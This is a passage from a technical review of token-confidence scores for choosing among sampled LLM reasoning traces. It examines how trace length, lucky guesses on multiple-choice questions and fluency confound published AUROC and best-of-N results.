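$$\text{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \#\{(r,r') : r \in R_q^+,\ r' \in R_q^-,\ c(r) > c(r')\}}{\sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|}$$

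This metric is the share of same-question pairs in which the correct trace has the higher score. The formula gives no credit for ties. One of the tested scores can only be 0 or 1, so it must tie often. The metric's reported value for that score is 52.2%, which suggests that the actual calculation gave ties half credit, as AUROC does.

They compared four confidence methods, averaging over nine models and four benchmarks, with 30 traces per question. In the first two, the model rates its own answer, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100. In P(True), the model also answers 0 or 1, but the score is the probability it gives to the token "1". The fourth, length-adjusted probability, is the only one computed from the trace's tokens, and equals $e$ raised to their mean log-probability.

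| Confidence method | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Traces saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-adjusted probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy, after a single adjustment to the scale of the scores. The last column compares the ten traces used in a confidence-weighted vote with the number that plain majority voting needed for the same accuracy. Majority voting needed 18.6 traces to match the vote weighted by P(True), which therefore used 46% fewer traces.

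Calibration did not predict how many traces each method saved in this comparison. The best-calibrated method saved the fewest, but P(True), the second-best calibrated, saved the most. The length-adjusted probability had the largest calibration error and came second in savings. Ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by savings, although a random ordering would match one time in 24.

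Taubenfeld and colleagues also checked whether confidence tracks anything a person would notice in a trace. Two doctoral students read 90 responses to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, without seeing the confidence scores or the right answers. Each response had either the highest or the lowest confidence of three responses to its question. The students found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. Low confidence was associated with missing calculations and final answers that weren't among the options, but much less with wavering between options. The sample is small and includes only questions on which weighted and plain voting disagreed.

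### Token-level scores within a problem

The 59.0% for length-adjusted probability comes from instruction-tuned models whose traces were typically hundreds of tokens long. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested self-certainty and the DeepConf scores on five reasoning models and four benchmarks of hard problems, three in mathematics and one in science. They sampled 128 traces per problem, or 64 for Ministral3-14B. The values below are within-problem AUROCs, averaged for this report over the four benchmarks.

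| Model | Self-certainty | Bottom-10% | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Tail confidence has the highest average for every model, which supports Fu and colleagues' decision to look at the end of the trace. But bottom-10% confidence does no better than self-certainty, although the histograms suggested it would.

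For Ministral3-14B, all three confidence scores had AUROCs below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so incorrect traces tended to receive higher scores than correct ones. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain this reversal. Ministral3-14B got about 35% of its traces right on AIME 2025, where tail confidence had an AUROC of 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B had similar accuracy on the science problems (34%), but tail confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 there.

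The individual results are noisy because only problems with both correct and incorrect traces count. Nemotron3-30B probably had few such problems on AIME 2025, since it got 90% of its traces right and the test has only 30 problems. Iwase and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, the cut-and-continue signal that produced the per-problem AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.80 mentioned earlier.

### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions

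On a multiple-choice test, even a very good confidence score can't reach an AUROC of 1 if some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi derives a ceiling for this case. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing right, which is 0.25 with four options. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. Then $a = K + (1-K)c$, which gives

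$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Known answers make up $K/a$ of the correct answers, and lucky guesses make up the remaining $(1-K)c/a$. At best, a score ranks every known answer above every wrong one. It cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those pairs contribute one half:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

Google's Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option subset of GPQA. By the formula, it answered 18.1% of the questions correctly without guessing, 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and the AUROC ceiling is 0.735. Althoubi measured an AUROC of 0.605 for agreement, a score based on how often the model's eight traces gave the same answer. That is 21% of the way from chance (0.5) to 1, but 45% of the way to the ceiling. The correction nearly disappears with open-ended answers. For example, AIME answers are whole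 numbers from 0 to 999, so the ceiling at the same accuracy would be above 0.999.

The assumption that the model guesses evenly is doubtful, though. Two wrong answers from Gemma-3-12B to the same GPQA-Diamond question matched 62% of the time, while even guessing among three wrong options would give 33%. Althoubi argues that departures from the assumption can only lower the ceiling, because partial knowledge means the model fully knows fewer answers. But firm misconceptions would raise it. If the model always chose the same wrong option on the questions it got wrong, none of its correct answers would be lucky, and the ceiling would be 1. The true limit could therefore be higher than 0.735, which is an estimate from a simple model of guessing. All 16 AUROCs that Althoubi compared with their ceilings fell at least 0.094 below them, but this doesn't confirm the ceilings, because weak scores would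 fall below higher ones too.

Suppose, as before, that a model either answers a question reliably or guesses. All its traces are then correct on the first kind of question, and only luck separates correct from incorrect traces on the second, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 for every score. The whole gap between 0.5 and 0.735 comes from distinguishing these two kinds of question. Selection can work only on problems that the model has the ability to solve but gets wrong in some traces through mistakes.

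### Which published figures are pooled

The table sorts the published results by the pairs they compare. The first two entries are inferences from how the papers describe their data.

| Source | What it measured | Pairs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Histograms of mean, bottom-10% and tail confidence | Apparently pooled | No AUROC given |
| *Confidence Geometry* | Learned score and DeepConf scores | Apparently pooled | Plotted as curves |
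| Althoubi | Agreement between traces | Pooled | 0.605 for Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond |
| *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* | Logit gap | Both | 0.799 pooled, 0.583 within |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Length-adjusted probability | Within-problem | 59.0% |
| Iwase and colleagues | Tail confidence | Within-problem | 0.35 to 0.76 |
| *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* | DeepConf scores | Within-problem, answered traces only | Discussed under trace length |

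Even the within-problem figures are not fully comparable. Taubenfeld and colleagues count every pair of correct and incorrect traces equally, so a question with 30 traces contributes 225 pairs if 15 are correct and 29 if only one is. Iwase and colleagues compute an AUROC for each problem and give every problem the same weight.

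## Trace length

Comparing traces of the same problem controls for difficulty but not for length, which can differ by thousands of tokens. If longer traces are wrong more often, a score that measured only length would still tend to rank correct traces above incorrect ones.

### Three ways length affects a score

The vote by raw probability that Wang and colleagues tested uses a summed log-probability, which falls with every token. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compares sequence probability with length for OpenThinker2-32B, a reasoning model. Averaged over ten datasets, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.744, against 0.728 for ranking the responses from shortest to longest, so the token probabilities added very little to a token count.

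Dividing the sum by the length removes this effect, but the mean can still rise or fall with length if long traces contain a different mix of tokens from short ones. Suppose every trace opens with 50 uncertain tokens at −0.8 and continues at −0.2. A 100-token trace then has a mean of −0.5, and a 400-token trace has a mean of about −0.28, so the longer one looks more confident. It would look less confident if its extra tokens were, on average, less confident than the short trace's average of −0.5.

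*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) measured these trends on 2,000 random examples from each of several datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B, which had no reasoning training. As outputs got longer, confidence fell when measured by total probability but rose when measured by perplexity or mean entropy, the two scores meant to correct for length. On GSM8K, accuracy fell as answers got longer, so confidence on those two scores rose while accuracy dropped. In the small reasoning model described later in this section, mean token confidence on GSM8K falls with length, so the trend can go either way.

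The lowest group confidence falls with length for another reason. A longer trace has more windows in which confidence could dip. The lowest of 2 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 5 is 1.16 below, and the lowest of 10 is 1.54 below. Traces of 4,096, 10,240 and 20,480 tokens contain 2, 5 and 10 separate windows of 2,048 tokens, so the longest would tend to get the lowest score even if the model were no less confident overall. Real windows overlap and are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

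The other DeepConf scores have less of this problem. If window scores were normally distributed, the average of the lowest 10% would level off at about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean as traces got longer. Once a trace is longer than the tail, tail confidence always covers the same number of tokens, so extra length doesn't give it more chances to fall.

### Length and correctness across problems

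Longer traces tend to be wrong more often. *U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models on four benchmarks and found that the median incorrect trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, though the two length distributions overlapped substantially. To isolate the effect of length, the paper also kept the question and answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning without adding information. Some uncertainty estimates then rose while others fell, which *U-Space* attributes to how they combine tokens.

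Devic and colleagues argue that training a model to reason makes length informative. They tested six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten datasets of mostly factual and multiple-choice questions. Length predicted correctness about as well as asking the model how confident it was, with average AUROCs within two or three points. Length was much less informative in the Qwen2.5 models without reasoning training.

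They also checked whether this came from the way GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models, divides each response's training signal by its length. The division gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which could teach a model to write at length when it is wrong. They trained a 7B model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. Length's average AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO. The effect therefore doesn't require the division, although both increases are small.

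Althoubi disputes the role of reasoning training. He ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, and also tested two Olmo-3-Think reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models that had no reasoning training. The study counts each Qwen3 mode as a separate model, so it reports eight models from six sets of weights. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per trace. The Qwen3 models wrote about 4.5 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

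On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, ranking by length gave AUROCs from 0.838 to 0.929, with the highest from Gemma-3-27B. The reasoning models averaged 0.872 and the others 0.878. Althoubi had predicted that length would matter more with reasoning on, and he reports that this prediction failed.

He attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. He argues that response length varies little on datasets like those Devic and colleagues used, but varies widely with difficulty in competition mathematics. His formula for lucky guesses puts the highest possible AUROC between 0.735 and 0.927 on GPQA-Diamond, but at 0.98 or more on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, so guessing can explain only part of the gap.

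Answer format doesn't fully explain the earlier study's results, though. For OpenThinker2-32B, length had an AUROC of 0.810 on TriviaQA, where answers are free text, and 0.795 on MedQA, which is multiple choice. Devic and colleagues also used the same datasets to compare models before and after reasoning training, so the answer format didn't change. The two studies are compatible if reasoning training can strengthen the link between length and correctness but isn't necessary for it.

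Both studies compare responses to different questions, so question difficulty affects their AUROCs. Devic and colleagues tried to account for this with 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted into difficulty levels. Length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. However, questions at the same level can differ in difficulty, and the researchers acknowledge that another measure of difficulty might correlate better with length.

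Althoubi has eight traces per problem but doesn't report AUROC within problems, so his AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 are weak evidence on whether the shortest of several attempts at one problem is the best choice.

### When grading depends on length

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) describes another way to overestimate how well length predicts correctness. If the grader makes more mistakes on long answers, and the confidence score also depends on length, the score looks more accurate than it is because it predicts the grader's mistakes. The study compared seven grading methods across four models and four datasets. Ranking answers by length did well when the grader measured word overlap with a reference answer, but came last when another language model judged correctness.

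Mathematics benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because the grader only has to match a final answer. Althoubi relies on this, but notes an exception in his multiple-choice results. His grader marked answers wrong when it couldn't match them to an option, and these answers were longer than average, especially those from the Gemma models. This would make length look more useful than it is on those questions.

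Unfinished traces inflate the AUROC of length in particular because they are the longest. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length on AIME, 28% of its incorrect traces contained no final answer.

### Length against confidence within problems

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a method that starts several traces on the same problem and votes among the first few to finish. On four benchmarks, voting among the first three beat majority voting at every compute budget. The method doesn't use token probabilities, so a confidence score could also improve selection by favouring short traces.

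In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Pragna Mallappa tested this possibility with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The model generated 16 traces for each of 500 problems, 200 from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace.

| | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per trace | 3,761 | 2,081 |
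| Traces that reached the token limit | 17.7% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy of a single trace | 78.6% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of majority voting | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Problems with at least one correct trace | 92.5% | 98.0% |
| Problems with mixed outcomes | 31 | 96 |

Only the 31 and 96 problems with both correct and incorrect traces count towards the within-problem AUROC. The analysis leaves out unfinished traces, which make up about 83% of the traces counted as wrong on MATH500. Including them would have made length look like an excellent predictor there.

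To test whether confidence adds anything to length, Mallappa subtracted the part of each score that length could predict. Let $s_{qt}$ be the score of trace $t$ on problem $q$, and $\ell_{qt}$ the logarithm of its length. The corrected score is

$$r_{qt} = (s_{qt} - \bar{s}_q) - b\,(\ell_{qt} - \bar{\ell}_q)$$

Here $\bar{s}_q$ and $\bar{\ell}_q$ are the averages for problem $q$, and $b$ is a single slope fitted across all problems. A trace has a high corrected score if the model was more confident than expected for a trace of that length.

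| Within-problem AUROC | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 (0.372 to 0.607) | 0.520 (0.463 to 0.575) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Length did better than the lowest group confidence on MATH500 by 0.130, though the interval is wide (0.019 to 0.257). On GSM8K the two were about equal. After the correction, the lowest group confidence was no better than chance on either benchmark. Mean confidence also dropped to chance.

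Mallappa also tried other ways of smoothing the confidence values, using four types of filter and seven window lengths. On MATH500, the best of the 28 combinations reached 0.684, 0.100 higher than DeepConf's usual window but still below trace length. Picking the best of 28 results probably inflates that score somewhat. No combination beat the usual window on GSM8K.

### Why the weakest window gets weaker

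How much a longer trace lowers the minimum window average depends on how confidence varies along the trace. If each token's confidence were independent of its neighbours', averaging over a 2,048-token window would shrink the random variation by a factor of about 45 (the square root of 2,048). Every window would then have nearly the same average, so a longer trace would have only a slightly lower minimum.

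Real confidence values drift slowly, however, so a stretch of low values can last long enough to lower the confidence of a whole window. Mallappa measured this drift with a power spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's variation is slow and how much is fast. Most of the variation was slow. Power fell with frequency $f$ roughly as $1/f^{0.7}$ to $1/f^{0.8}$, whereas independent values would have given a flat spectrum.

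The next test made comparisons within single traces of at least 6,144 tokens, which rules out differences between traces as an explanation. Mallappa calculated the lowest group confidence in the first 2,048 tokens of each trace, then in longer and longer openings of the same trace. Between 2,048 and 6,144 tokens, this value fell by an average of 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Some fall is expected because a minimum can't rise as more windows are added, so the test also needed comparison signals with known properties.

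Shuffling the confidence values within each trace destroyed their slow drift and shrank the fall to 0.15. A second comparison kept the signal's spectrum but randomised its phases, which are the positions of the slow and fast waves that make it up. This kept the amount of drift but changed where the high and low stretches came, and the fall was 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K. Slow drift is therefore enough to produce a fall at least as large as the real one, without any link to whether the reasoning is correct.

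The explanation fits MATH500 better than GSM8K. Among correct MATH500 traces, the lowest group confidence had a rank correlation of −0.50 with length, while mean confidence had one of only −0.08, so most of the link came from taking the minimum. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so their lowest group confidence was just their mean confidence. Mean confidence had a correlation of −0.50 with length there, so the model was less confident on average in longer solutions.

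The spectrum also contained a small signal that length doesn't explain. Confidence varied more from one token to the next in incorrect traces, while correct traces had more variation over periods of about 18 tokens. Mallappa suggests, but did not test, that correct traces might have a steadier rhythm from step to step, since 18 tokens is about the length of a short sentence or equation. After controlling for length, a score based on the fastest variation had an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K, though the GSM8K interval still included 0.5.

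A score trained to combine eight frequency bands did better on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.601 after the correction (interval 0.543 to 0.657). On MATH500 its corrected AUROC was 0.509, though each round of training used only about 25 problems. Adding the fast-variation score to length did not improve on length alone on either benchmark.

### Filtering and early stopping in the audit

Mallappa also used each score to filter the traces before voting, keeping between 6% and 75% of them. On MATH500, accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 92.0%, compared with 92.0% for a vote over all the traces. On GSM8K, it ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%, compared with 91.0%. No score was consistently better than the full vote.

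The MATH500 result is weak evidence against filtering because even perfect selection would have fixed only one of the 200 problems. The model found a correct answer at least once on 92.5% of them, and majority voting already got 92.0% right. GSM8K was a better test because perfect selection could have fixed 21 of 300 problems.

Mallappa simulated early stopping on finished traces. Four traces per problem ran to the end and set the normal confidence level. The simulation monitored the other 12 and could stop each one after its first 128 tokens. A stopped trace lost its vote. The stopping rules included DeepConf's 2,048-token average and CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a lasting drop in a noisy signal. CUSUM adds up how far confidence falls below normal, resets to zero when confidence recovers, and stops the trace if the total gets too high.

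Neither stopping rule beat sampling fewer traces. On MATH500, with half the tokens of the full vote, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. With 70% of the tokens, accuracy was 90.8% for fewer traces, 89.4% for CUSUM and 88.7% for DeepConf's average. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other, or about two problems.

Cutting every trace off at a fixed length was far worse, even though longer traces were wrong more often. Mallappa found that the cutoff removed long traces that would have added votes for the correct answer. A fixed cutoff also most affects problems that need long solutions, whereas ranking by length within a problem compares each trace only with other attempts at that problem.

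Mallappa limits the conclusions to these data, which come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, two benchmarks and one temperature. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had mixed outcomes. Fu and colleagues reported DeepConf's gains for much larger models on harder problems, where traces are longer and length may relate to correctness differently. The audit shows why such experiments should also report how well length alone would have done, but it doesn't show that confidence filtering fails there.

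### What happens when length is removed

Subtracting everything that length predicts from a confidence score may remove real information along with the bias. A model that can't find a working approach to a problem may write a longer trace, with lower confidence, and then give a wrong answer. Length and low confidence would then both result from the same failure, so the correction would remove some of the drop in confidence that correctly indicated a wrong answer.

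Vashurin and colleagues built their correction with this in mind. They first fit a straight line that predicts an output's uncertainty from its length, then subtract the prediction. For translation, where quality hardly depended on length, they stop there. For GSM8K and summarisation, where it did, they fit a second line that predicts quality from length and use it to put the genuine trend back:

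$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat{u}(L) - \hat{q}(L)$$

Here $u$ is the original uncertainty, $\hat{u}(L)$ is the uncertainty expected at length $L$, and $\hat{q}(L)$ is the expected quality at that length. Subtracting the expected quality gives outputs a higher uncertainty score if outputs of their length are usually poor. Fitting the line $\hat{q}(L)$ requires examples with known correct answers.

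Each confidence measure was tested by discarding the most uncertain outputs and checking how much the average quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. On GSM8K, correcting for length raised the result by 0.09 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean entropy, but did not raise it for total probability. The corrected measures include length as a predictor of accuracy, so the gains don't show that confidence works better without length. Total probability probably gained nothing because it already fell with length, as accuracy did.

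Althoubi corrected for length using ranks instead of a linear fit, so that the correction could handle curved relationships. The correction raised the AUROC of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, from 0.466 to 0.510. Correcting for length can therefore improve a score's AUROC, though here it only brought the probe up to about chance. The AUROC of a count of hedging words fell from 0.807 to 0.474 in the same kind of test.

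Mallappa's GSM8K figures are consistent with the objection. The lowest group confidence and length had a within-problem rank correlation of −0.75. If they were correlated only because both reflected the same trouble equally well, and the scores were normally distributed, removing the effect of length would reduce the AUROC of confidence from 0.625 to about 0.55. Mallappa's corrected value was 0.520, but the interval extends to 0.575, so the result is compatible with either a weak signal of this kind or none.

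The objection is less convincing for MATH500, where length was the better predictor and the drift tests showed that the lowest group confidence falls within a trace simply because the trace gets longer. The objection also matters less for choosing between traces on either benchmark, because a user who already knew the lengths would have gained nothing measurable from the lowest group confidence, regardless of why the two scores overlap.

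### A score learned from the whole sequence

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* uses a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict correctness from a sequence of token confidences. The experiments do not control for length, either with a length-only baseline or with an AUROC that removes the effect of length, although the main ones used the same 1.5B model as Mallappa's audit.

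The network takes the last 2,048 token confidences of a trace as input. If the trace is shorter, the software fills the start of the input with zeros. A mask keeps these zeros out of the average that forms the network's final summary, but the network can still detect where the trace begins and could learn to recognise short traces from this. In the audit, 75% of answered GSM8K traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so this could affect most of the data on that benchmark.

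NeuralConf's AUROC generally rose as the input grew from 4 tokens to 2,048. *Confidence Geometry* interprets this as evidence that information about correctness builds up along the trace. But a longer input also contains more information about trace length. Nearly all traces fill a 4-token input, while a 2,048-token input allows the network to distinguish a trace of 500 tokens from one of 1,500. One comparison removed this clue by using only traces of at least 2,048 tokens, but it measured how well correct and incorrect traces formed separate clusters and did not report an AUROC.

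A test with short windows is better evidence that NeuralConf detects more than length. Each input was a 64-token window, so its size couldn't reveal the trace's length. Windows near the end of the trace generally predicted correctness better than earlier ones. However, the test appears to compare traces from different questions, and only long traces have windows far from the end, so the earlier and later windows don't come from quite the same traces.

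In voting, NeuralConf beat the best of the other methods by only about one question out of 300 on each benchmark. None of those methods used trace length.

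## Local fluency and the logic between steps

A trace can read well sentence by sentence and still be wrong because its steps don't fit together. Suppose a trace about Henry's 60-mile bike trip includes the sentence "His second stop was 15 miles before the end, so it was at mile 45." This is fluent and true. The next sentence, "Therefore, he rode 45 miles between the stops," is just as fluent, but it doesn't follow, because the first stop was at mile 20. A confidence score that responded only to how well each sentence reads would not be lower because of this error.

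Token probabilities could reflect local fluency or the logic between steps. A step that doesn't follow from the earlier text might make the model less certain, but the next word also depends heavily on the words near it. Hojin Kim and Jaehyung Kim (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Reasoning or Fluency?* and concluded that confidence scores mostly capture surface fluency and how familiar the text is to the model. Their averages support this, but the results for individual models and benchmarks are less clear.

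### Breaking the links between steps

Kim and Kim sampled ten traces per question at temperature 0.8 from three models, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The questions came from MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and two multiple-choice logic tests, LogiQA (651 questions) and AR-LSAT (230 questions from the American law-school admission test). They then ran each finished trace through a scoring model and computed its mean log-probability, its self-certainty and a version of its entropy that covers only the more likely tokens. The baseline was the accuracy of best-of-N selection with each score.

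They then disrupted the traces or the scoring model and selected again. They reasoned that if accuracy held up, the score had not depended on what the disruption removed.

Two disruptions limited the text the scoring model could use. One blocked attention (the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier text) between reasoning steps, so earlier steps could not affect a later step's score. The other also hid the question. In a third test, Kim and Kim scored the traces with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. They also changed the traces themselves by shuffling the sentences, paraphrasing them or cutting off the end.

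Average accuracy changed little. With self-certainty on Qwen's traces, blocking attention between steps lowered it from 51.8% to 50.0%, and hiding the question as well lowered it to 49.4%. Shuffling changed accuracy averaged over all three scores from 48.7% to 48.4% for Qwen, from 29.1% to 29.0% for Llama, and from 31.9% to 33.0% for Phi.

GPQA-Diamond was an exception. Qwen's accuracy there fell from 52.0% to 45.5% under the first kind of masking and to 42.9% under the second, which is 13 and 18 fewer correct answers out of 198. This benchmark accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in Qwen's five-benchmark average.

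### Opposite changes that cancel out

Averaging over the three confidence scores hides large changes in opposite directions. The table shows best-of-N accuracy on Llama's traces, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Score | Original | Shuffled sentences | 0.5B scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 32.0% | 30.1% | 28.9% |
| Mean log-probability | 24.5% | 26.5% | 29.3% |
| Entropy | 30.6% | 30.4% | 29.7% |
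| Average of the three | 29.1% | 29.0% | 29.3% |

The average across the scores barely moved, even though self-certainty got worse under both disruptions and mean log-probability got better by about as much or more. With the small scoring model, all three scores ended up between 28.9% and 29.7%.

The gain for mean log-probability probably reflects how badly it did at first. On MATH-500 it picked a correct trace for only 21.0% of Llama's questions, against 46.2% for self-certainty. Kang and colleagues had found a possible reason in another Llama model, where negative perplexity favoured responses that never reached an answer. Negative perplexity ranks traces in the same order as mean log-probability. If a score does worse than choosing at random, disrupting it can bring accuracy up towards the random level. In that case, an improvement after shuffling indicates a bad score and is little evidence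 of whether the score was sensitive to logic.

### Where selection had room to change

To interpret a small change in accuracy, a reader needs to know how large the change could have been. Let $a$ be the accuracy of selection, $r$ the accuracy of picking a trace at random, and $u$ the share of questions with at least one correct trace, which is the best that any selection rule could do. The share of the possible gain that a score achieves is

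$$g = \frac{a-r}{u-r}$$

Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 was 95.6% with self-certainty. Suppose random choice would have given 94% and perfect selection 97%. Self-certainty would then have achieved just over half of the possible gain, but a disruption that destroyed all its information would lower accuracy by only 1.6 points, or eight questions out of 500, so a result of "no substantial drop" would have been almost guaranteed.

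On GPQA-Diamond, self-certainty selected a correct Phi trace 21.7% of the time, below the 23.9% that Kim and Kim report as Phi's average accuracy there. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With 198 questions, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the result is consistent with choosing at random. Shuffling raised the selection accuracy to 27.8%, which is also within the range of chance. These results can't show whether shuffling removes useful information from the score, because the score had none before the shuffling.

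AR-LSAT has five options per question, and the three models scored between 15.7% and 22.6%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

Another reason to doubt the GSM8K results is that Kim and Kim report a score of 36.4% for Qwen in one table and about 90% in another. The lower score is hard to believe for a model that solves 95.6% of harder competition problems, and a fault in extracting or matching the final answers could explain it. Llama and Phi also scored only 30.1% and 32.7% on these grade-school problems.

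The next table gives accuracy with self-certainty for six of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark. It leaves out GSM8K, Qwen's near-perfect MATH-500 results and every multiple-choice result within five points of guessing.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Shuffled sentences | 0.5B scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 52.0% | 44.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen, LogiQA | 52.2% | 53.0% | 49.2% |
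| Llama, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 41.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama, LogiQA | 38.9% | 36.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 48.8% | 44.0% |
| Phi, LogiQA | 36.9% | 36.7% | 33.8% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy in five of the six cases, with an average drop of 2.4 points across all six. Using the small scoring model lowered it in every case, by an average of 5.0 points. In the other nine combinations, shuffling raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points. Selecting cases after seeing the results can mislead, although these six were chosen using only the original accuracies and the doubts about GSM8K, not the size of any drop. Three of the shuffling changes are also smaller than one point.

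Self-certainty therefore seems less useful when the sentences are out of order, at least where it was useful with them in order. How much less is still unclear, because it depends on $r$ and $u$ for each combination. A drop from 46.2% to 41.4% could remove a small part of the gain over random choice or nearly all of it.

### The same disruption to every trace

Even a large enough set of suitable questions would leave a gap in the argument, because Kim and Kim disrupted all ten traces for a question in the same way. Suppose the traces have self-certainty scores between 14 and 17, and shuffling the sentences lowers every score by 3. The same trace still scores highest, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the scores responded strongly to sentence order.

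To be useful for selection, a confidence score should be lower for a trace with a logical gap than for one without. A more direct test of this would be to change one step so that it no longer follows from the earlier ones, keep the rest of the wording fixed, and compare the two traces' scores.

The masking tests also preserve the arithmetic within each step as well as its fluency. A scoring model that sees only the line "60 − 20 − 15 = 25" can still assign a higher probability to 25 than to 35. If incorrect traces contain more arithmetic errors, the score could favor correct traces based on single steps. Accurate selection under masking is therefore evidence that selection doesn't need the links between steps, but not that it relies on fluency alone.

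A paraphrasing test may support the same conclusion. Kim and Kim had each sentence rewritten in a clear, formal style that changed its phrasing and structure as much as possible but kept the mathematics the same. If confidence mostly measured how fluently the original trace read, giving all the traces the same polished style should have changed the ranking. Selection with self-certainty or mean log-probability lost only 0.2 points, and selection with entropy lost nothing. The scores may therefore depend on something the rewriting preserved, such as the mathematical content or the approximate length. But Kim and Kim ran this test only on Qwen's MATH-500 traces, where 0.2 points is one question and almost any ranking would have done well.

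Kim and Kim ran the truncation test on the same traces, keeping only the opening of each, with limits from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens. Accuracy with self-certainty stayed largely stable, and they take competitive results at 5,000 to 10,000 tokens as a sign that a short opening is enough. However, they report an average trace length of about 22,000 characters, or roughly 5,500 to 7,300 tokens at a typical three or four characters per token. A limit of 10,000 tokens would therefore leave an average trace whole, and only the shortest limits would remove most of its reasoning. Fu and colleagues found that confidence in the first 10% of a trace was a poor predictor of correctness, though their traces were longer and their problems harder.

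### Errors and versions

Kim and Kim's preprint is also inconsistent about self-certainty for the small scoring model on Qwen's GPQA-Diamond traces, reporting both 32.8% and the 45.0% in the table above. Either is a clear drop from 52.0%, but a drop to 32.8% would be by far the largest effect in the study.

The printed formula for self-certainty also lacks the minus sign in Kang and colleagues' version, so taken literally it would score the least confident trace highest. The omission is probably a misprint, since selecting traces by self-certainty gave the highest average accuracy of the three scores, at 38.7%, compared with 37.1% for entropy and 33.7% for mean log-probability.

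PulseAugur, a site that collects announcements of new research, lists a second version of the preprint as replacing the first but doesn't describe the changes. The revision may explain some of the conflicting numbers, but at least one conflict, described below, is between two tables in the same version.

### Subtracting what a step scores on its own

Kim and Kim also proposed a new score that should respond to the links between steps. They call it the contrastive causality metric:

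$$R_{\text{causal}}(y) = R(y) - \alpha\,\widehat{R}(y)$$

Here $R(y)$ is the ordinary confidence score (self-certainty) of trace $y$, $\widehat{R}(y)$ is its score with the earlier steps masked from the scoring model, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Suppose one trace scores 16 normally and 14 with masking, while another scores 15.5 and 11. Self-certainty ranks the first trace higher. The contrastive scores are $16 - 0.5 \times 14 = 9$ and $15.5 - 0.5 \times 11 = 10$, which rank the second trace higher because its confidence depends more on earlier steps.

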